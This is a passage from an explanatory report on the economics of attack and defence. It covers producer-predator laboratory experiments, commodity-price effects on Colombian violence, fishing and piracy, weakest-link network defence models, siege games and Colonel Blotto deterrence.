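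Duffy and Kim ran a different experiment, in which ten players each chose to be a producer or a predator in each of 30 rounds. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, and predators spent all their time stealing. Let D be the ratio of a producer's defence time to its production time. Predators earn more than producers if D is below a number θ, which measures how effective predators are, and less if D is above it. In the experiment θ was 3.4, so predators earned more if producers spent less than 77% of their time on defence.

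If everybody chooses at the same time, 77% of the players are predators in equilibrium, and the producers spend 77% of their time on defence. Each player earns about 31 cents a round, by this report's calculation from the payoff formulas. In a second version, an eleventh player, who earned the same as a producer, set one defence level for all producers and announced it before the others chose their occupations. Setting defence at 80%, the next available step above the dividing line, should make everybody a producer and earn each of them $1.20.

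In the first version, players came close to the predicted mixture of producers and predators, but producers often chose too little defence, which drew in too many predators. In a few rounds of one session, everybody was a predator and nobody produced anything. Most players switched back and forth between the two occupations. In the second version, groups reached the equilibrium without predators more quickly and more consistently, although some of the players in charge first tried less defence, without much success.

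The defence level is almost the same in the two equilibria, 77% and 80%, but most people are predators in one and nobody is in the other. The difference arises because a single decision-maker sets the defence and can't undercut it, and everybody knows about it before choosing how to make a living. This is strong evidence that visible defence can deter people who have an alternative, although a producer who has to spend four fifths of its time on guard is not well off. The design can't separate the effect of announcing the defence from that of having one person set it.

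### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Outside the laboratory, the two effects of production are hard to separate, because a boom usually makes both work and theft more rewarding. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, separated them by studying the Colombian civil war, which involved left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government.

Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so a fall in its price lowers rural wages, and with them the income that a recruit gives up by joining an armed group. Producing oil takes a lot of capital and few workers, so a rise in its price barely raises wages but increases the money that armed groups can steal. Dube and Vargas call these the opportunity cost effect and the rapacity effect. In terms of the contest, a lower coffee price makes the attacker's peaceful alternative worse, and a higher oil price makes the spoils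 larger.

They followed violence in more than 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. World prices are the same for the whole country, so they compared places that produced a lot of a commodity with places that produced little of it as its price changed. When the coffee price fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in the municipalities that grew more coffee. When the oil price rose, both municipal revenue and violence rose more in the oil region.

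The estimated size of the coffee effect depends on the version of the study. In a 2009 draft, *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas estimated that the 68% fall in coffee prices between 1997 and 2003 led to 4% more guerrilla attacks and 7% more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee municipality than in places without coffee. Their later estimates, which appear in a Spanish translation, *Choques en los Precios de los Productos Básicos y Conflicto Civil*, are 18% and 31%. The direction is the same in both versions, but the fourfold difference in size is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

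The draft estimated that a 137% rise in the oil price between 1998 and 2005 led to 13% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality, and 27% more in those that pipelines passed through. Armed groups drilled into pipelines and sold the oil, and they extorted money from town budgets that received oil royalties.

Coffee and oil differ in more than the labour they need, so something else could explain the result. Oil is politically prominent, for example, and armed groups might attack it for strategic reasons. Dube and Vargas therefore looked at six other exports and found the same pattern. Higher prices for crops such as sugar, bananas and tobacco went with less violence, while higher prices for coal and gold went with more.

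They also considered whether farmers who lost money on coffee had turned to coca, the raw material for cocaine, and so brought the drug war to their districts. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee areas. Nor had the state withdrawn its forces. Government attacks on armed groups rose with both price shocks, so weaker enforcement doesn't explain the violence.

The government fought harder where and when violence rose. Similarly, defenders in the spending contest spend more against a more determined attacker and still lose more often. The data don't show how much worse the violence would have been without the extra government effort.

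The Colombian evidence supports the general idea that better-paid work draws people away from armed groups and that richer targets attract them. It does little to test the threshold in the production model, because nobody measured a fixed cost of working, and the attacker was an organisation that hired from the same villages as the coffee farms, whereas the model's attacker is a single player dividing up its own budget.

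### Fishing and piracy

Piracy is a closer match to the individual choice between work and attack, because a boat and its crew can't fish and raid ships at the same time. Axbard (2016), in *Income Opportunities and Sea Piracy in Indonesia*, used satellite data to build a monthly measure of local fishing conditions and found that better income opportunities for fishermen reduced piracy. Fishing conditions help isolate the effect of income because they affect little else. The American Economic Association's summary of the study explains that a drought or heat wave changes many things at once, which makes it hard to tell whether lost income leads people into crime.

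The same logic seems to apply to piracy. Using data on more than 3,000 pirate attacks, *The political economy of plunder* reports that the prices of labour-intensive and capital-intensive commodities strongly affect the number of attacks in a country's waters each month, and argues that poor job prospects are part of the cause. But in a later article, *Captain Phillips and the Causes of Piracy*, the same researchers (Jablonski and Oliver, 2014) discuss a film in which a Somali pirate suggests that he had no other way to live, and they call the actual relationship between economic circumstances and piracy more complicated.

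Mongabay (2024) reports on a study of Indonesia between 1990 and 2017, which found more piracy in places with less illegal fishing. One of the researchers, Maria Lourdes Palomares, described the two as substitutes and warned that a crackdown on illegal fishing could push people into piracy if it did nothing about poverty and joblessness. In the model's terms, the crackdown would take away the attacker's other income.

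By contrast, an analysis published by Brookings, an American research institute, found that piracy rises sharply in areas with more illegal fishing. It suggests that small-scale fishermen turn to piracy when they expect foreign industrial fleets to empty their waters.

The difference may depend on who does the illegal fishing. Local people who fish illegally do it for a living, so stopping them leaves them with less to lose by turning to piracy, whereas illegal fishing by foreign fleets destroys local people's livelihood. In both cases piracy is associated with losing another way to earn a living, but both findings are correlations, and weak policing alone could easily lead to more of both crimes. In the Brookings account, expected future losses also matter, so a fisherman might turn pirate while his catch is still good. A measure of current income, such as this month's fishing conditions,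 would miss that.

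## Several points of entry

A pipeline stops if a saboteur destroys any one of its pumping stations, so its defender has to protect them all. Economists call this a weakest-link contest, a term that Hirshleifer coined in 1983 for the dikes around an island, which stays dry only if they all hold.

If a defender holds each target with probability 0.9 and the outcomes are independent, it holds all of its targets 81% of the time when there are two, 66% when there are four, 35% when there are ten and 12% when there are twenty. To hold all ten with probability 0.9, it must hold each one with probability about 0.99.

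Defending every target is expensive under the ratio rule. Against an attack of 1 unit, a single target needs a defence of 9 to hold 90% of the time. If each of ten targets faces an attack of 1 unit, the defender needs about 94 units on each, or 944 in total, to hold them all 90% of the time. That is about a hundred times the defence needed for one target.

### Attack everything or attack one thing

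An attacker would adjust to such a defence, so the outcome depends on both sides' choices. Suppose the system is worth v_D to the defender if every target holds, and breaking it is worth v_A to the attacker. Both sides spend at the same time, at a cost of 1 per unit and with no limit on their budgets. Unlike the spoils in the earlier contests, the prize does not shrink as the defender spends more.

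Clark and Konrad (2007) solved this contest for the ratio rule in *Asymmetric Conflict*. The attacker attacks every target with equal force, because the first units spent on a target raise the chance of taking it the most. The defender also spreads its money equally. It holds each target with probability v_D/(v_A + v_D), and all n with probability (v_D/(v_A + v_D))^n.

This continues until v_D falls below (n − 1) × v_A. Below that threshold, the defender fights with probability v_D/((n − 1) × v_A) and otherwise spends nothing. When it fights, it holds each target with probability (n − 1)/n. With ten targets, that probability is 0.9, so a defender that fights keeps all ten about 35% of the time. It also spends about 35% of what they are worth to it, so on average it breaks even.

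Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, assumed instead that whoever spends more on a target wins it. In every equilibrium of their model, the attacker strikes at most one target, chosen at random, with a random amount of force.

This is because the defender can coordinate its spending. Suppose it picks one random amount between 0 and v_A, with every amount equally likely, and spends that amount on each target. An attack of x on one target then succeeds with probability x/v_A, so it brings in x on average, which is what it costs. A smaller attack on a second target would be wasted, because it could succeed only if the first attack also did.

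The attacker attacks any given target with probability v_A/v_D, so one more unit of defence on a target raises the chance of holding the whole system by 1/v_D, which is worth exactly one unit to the defender. If v_D is less than n × v_A, the attacker always attacks, and the defender gives up with probability 1 − v_D/(n × v_A).

The table compares the two solutions for a system worth 100 to the defender and 20 to the attacker. Its figures were calculated for this report, as were the others in this section that go beyond the published results.

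| Targets | Ratio rule: defender gives up | Ratio rule: average total defence | Ratio rule: every target holds | Higher spender wins: defender gives up | Higher spender wins: average total defence | Higher spender wins: every target holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 14 | 83% | never | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | never | 23 | 69% | never | 20 | 80% |
| 4 | never | 32 | 48% | never | 40 | 60% |
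| 6 | never | 33 | 33% | 17% | 42 | 42% |
| 10 | 44% | 19 | 19% | 50% | 25 | 25% |
| 20 | 74% | 9 | 9% | 75% | 12.5 | 12.5% |

The attacker behaves differently in the two solutions, but the defender gives up at nearly the same point. In this example, the defender always fights if there are at most six targets under the ratio rule, or at most five when the higher spender wins. If breaking the system is worth 40 to the attacker instead of 20, those limits fall to three and two.

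Total defence spending rises with the number of targets, then falls as the defender gives up more often. Its average never exceeds 37% of the system's value to the defender under the ratio rule, or 50% when the higher spender wins. A very low defence budget can therefore mean either that the defender faces little threat or that it has too many targets to protect.

Under the ratio rule, the attacker hits every target every time, so defence never prevents an attack. Under the rule that the higher spender wins, the attacker stays out in 80% of contests with one target, in only 20% with four, and never with five or more.

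Clark and Konrad found that even a defender with an advantage on every front gains nothing on average if there are enough fronts.

The same logic applies when each side has a fixed budget, as in the version that *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) defines. If the higher spender wins each target and the budget limits only average spending, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget holds a single target 95% of the time, but ten targets only 50% of the time.

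Backups can help a defender more than extra guards. Kovenock and Roberson also analysed systems in which some components have backups, so that the attacker must destroy a component and all its backups. In their formulas, a component with one backup counts as half a target, and one with two backups counts as a third of a target. In the example above, a defender with ten single targets breaks even and keeps the system 25% of the time. With two backups for each target, the defender keeps the system 67% of the time and gains 33 on average, before paying for the backups.

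### The siege game

An attacker may also strike targets one after another, or strike the same target repeatedly. *A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games* (2012) extends Clark and Konrad's model by letting the attacker choose between simultaneous and sequential attacks, and finds that the attacker prefers sequential ones.

Deck and Sheremeta (2012), in *Fight or Flight?*, studied a "game of siege", a sequence of battles each won by the side that spends more on it. Both sides learn the result of each battle before spending on the next. The game ends when the attacker wins a battle or the defender has won them all.

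The solution works backwards from the last battle. Suppose the system is worth 150 to the defender and 50 to the attacker. In the last battle, the defender gains 100 on average, the difference between the two values. The battle before it is therefore a fight over 100, which leaves the defender an average gain of 50. One battle earlier, the average gain is zero. If there were a fourth battle before these three, the defender would be fighting to continue a contest in which it only breaks even on average, so it should give up at once.

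In general, the defender should give up immediately if v_D is no more than (n − 1) × v_A. If it fights, it should spend the same amount on average in every battle after the first. The attacks should become weaker, because the defender has more at stake as it gets closer to the end.

Deck and Sheremeta tested this with 96 students at Chapman University in California. Each student played 20 contests, half as attacker and half as defender, against changing opponents. Winning was always worth 50 to the attacker.

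| Battles | Worth to the defender | Defender holds out, predicted | Defender holds out, observed | First-battle defence, predicted / observed | Last-battle defence, predicted / observed | Last-battle attack, predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 31% | 41% | 25 / 27 | 25 / 39 | 8 / 17 |
| 3 | 100 | 0% | 29% | 0 / 15 | 25 / 27 | 13 / 15 |
| 4 | 150 | 0% | 27% | 0 / 18 | 25 / 35 | 8 / 17 |

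As the theory predicts, defenders held out less often when there were more battles or when the system was worth less to them. But in the two versions where they should have given up at once, they spent nothing in fewer than 5% of first battles. Fighting on cost them an average of 7.5 units per contest in one version and 17.4 in the other, while giving up would have cost nothing.

The defenders' stubbornness also hurt the attackers, who should have gained almost 50 per contest but gained only 12 in one version and 3 in the other. A defender known to fight regardless might therefore discourage attacks, although the players here could not build a reputation because their opponents kept changing.

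Both sides spent more as the end approached, whereas theory predicts weaker attacks and steady defence. Attackers also tended to concentrate their force. In nearly half of the contests that lasted at least three battles, the largest attack was more than ten times the size of the next largest. Deck and Sheremeta note that if players enjoy winning itself, that could explain why defenders refuse to give up, but not why attackers put almost everything into one battle.

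### Four targets in the laboratory

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, compared the two solutions by having 96 Purdue University students attack or defend four targets at once. Half played under the ratio rule and half under the rule that the higher spender wins. Holding all four targets was worth 200 tokens to the defender. Taking at least one was worth 40 tokens to the attacker in 20 rounds and 80 in another 20. Students met a new opponent each round and switched roles halfway through each set of 20.

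Each cell in the next table gives the prediction first and the observed result second. Spending is the total for all four targets.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Total attack | Total defence | Attacker wins | Attacker strikes at most one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule, 40 | 13 / 18 | 64 / 78 | 52% / 51% | 0% / 54% |
| Ratio rule, 80 | 21 / 31 | 53 / 77 | 74% / 68% | 0% / 51% |
| Higher spender wins, 40 | 16 / 18 | 80 / 98 | 40% / 33% | 100% / 89% |
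| Higher spender wins, 80 | 25 / 31 | 63 / 63 | 69% / 68% | 100% / 81% |

Kovenock and Roberson's solution predicts the attackers' behaviour fairly well when the higher spender wins. Clark and Konrad's solution does not predict it well under the ratio rule, where attackers hit all four targets in only 24% of rounds with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger one. In the 2012 note's experiment, which also tested Clark and Konrad's model, attackers chose a single target 30% of the time.

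Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally focus on the one success they need. The mistake also costs attackers few tokens. Against the equilibrium defence in the first row, an attacker who concentrates on one target can earn up to 5.4 tokens per round on average, compared with 7.8 for spreading the attack. When the researchers matched the students' attacks against randomly chosen defences from the experiment, single-target attacks earned almost the same as attacks on all four targets. Single-target attacks did worse only when the researchers left out attackers who had greatly overspent.

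Defenders departed from the theory in a more costly way. Under the ratio rule, they should have cut their spending when the attacker's prize doubled, but they spent the same amount. The article's abstract, however, reports a fall under both rules. Defenders lost 14 tokens per round on average, when they would have broken even in equilibrium. Under the rule that the higher spender wins, they did cut their spending, and they left all four targets undefended 30% of the time, fairly close to the predicted 37.5%.

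Neither solution accurately predicts how much people spend. Attackers spent more than predicted under both rules, as did defenders in three of the four cases. Under the ratio rule, defenders also varied their spending widely between targets and rounds, although in equilibrium they spend the same amount on every target whenever they fight. Win rates were still fairly close to the predictions, perhaps because both sides overspent.

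### Committing to a defence before the attack

A defender who moves first can show the attacker either how much it has spent on each target or only the odds of each level of spending. Suppose again that the higher spender wins and that the system is worth 100 to the defender and 20 to the attacker.

| Defence | Average spending, four targets | Attacks come, four targets | Defender's average gain, four targets | Defender's average gain, six targets |
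|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 40 | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed and visible | 80 | never | 20 | 0 (not worth defending) |
| Random, with the odds public | 40 | never | 60 | 40 |

A fixed, visible defence has to be worth 20 on every target, because the attacker will choose the weakest one. It stops every attack but costs twice as much as the hidden defence, so the defender gains nothing on average by showing it. In the earlier contest over a single target, visibility did leave the defender better off, because its own spending had reduced the spoils.

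Public odds work much better. The defender uses the same random spending as in the hidden contest, plus slightly more, and announces the odds but not the actual amounts. No attack is worth making, because even the best one would only break even. The defender can afford to protect up to ten targets this way, instead of five.

*Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) shows how a defender who moves first should spread protection across targets that differ in value. In its example, one team protects its tanks against another team's drones. The attacker sees the odds that each tank is protected, then chooses which one to attack. The defender sets those odds so that every tank is equally attractive to the attacker.

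For instance, suppose a defender has one guard for three sites, which are worth 10, 6 and 4 to the attacker if unguarded. The attacker loses 2 if it attacks the guarded site. The guard should be at the first site 56% of the time, at the second 33% and at the third 11%. The attacker then expects to gain 3.3 whichever site it attacks.

The defender would use the same odds if both sides chose at the same time, but moving first also lets it influence which site the attacker picks. If the defender loses as much as the attacker gains when an unguarded site is attacked, it loses 3.6 on average from an attack on the third site and 4.4 from an attack on the first. By guarding the third site very slightly less, the defender can draw the attack there and lose 3.6 on average, compared with 3.9 if both sides chose at the same time.

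This is a small improvement, and the attacker still attacks. The defender would need the equivalent of 2.25 guards to make all three sites unattractive.

With many defenders, visible defence may only move the attack to somebody else, as Bose and Konrad (2020) point out.

### When neither side can secure its aim

In the contests discussed so far, the attacker's forces always carry out the attack. The 2026 model of troops who may desert drops that assumption and uses a Colonel Blotto game. In these games, two sides divide limited forces among several battlefields. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) trace them to the French mathematician Émile Borel in 1921.

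*Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* has two battlefields, but it is not a strict weakest-link contest because the attacker gains more from taking both than from taking one. Each defending soldier can capture one attacker, and a battlefield falls if any attacker gets through. The attacking troops know how likely each general is to choose each deployment, and they all desert if their average chance of capture is above a threshold.

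In the simplest example, each general has two soldiers and can send both to the same battlefield or one to each. If the threshold is below 50%, the defender can make the attackers desert whatever their general does. If it is 67% or higher, the attacking general can use the ordinary Blotto strategy of splitting the troops one time in three without risking desertion. The defender then keeps both battlefields one time in three.

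Between these levels, there is no equilibrium. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the attacking general uses the ordinary strategy. The defender can respond by always splitting its troops, which raises the chance of capture to 67%, so the attackers desert. To prevent this, the attacking general must split its troops no more than 20% of the time. The defender then does best to keep its two soldiers together. But against that defence, the attacking general does better to split its troops every time, since one of them is certain to get through. The defender then does best to split too, and the attackers desert again.

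At a threshold of 60%, the defender can guarantee keeping both battlefields at least a third of the time, and the attacking general can limit this to at most 40% of the time. The chance of desertion therefore helps the defender by at most seven percentage points, and it may not help at all.

The outcome also depends on what the attacking troops know. Suppose they see how both generals have deployed their forces but not which battlefield they are being sent to. Telling them which one can help the defender if they tolerate a chance of capture at least as high as the ratio of defending to attacking troops, because those sent against the heavier defence may desert. If they tolerate less than that, telling them can help the attacker, because some who would have deserted learn that their own battlefield is fairly safe.
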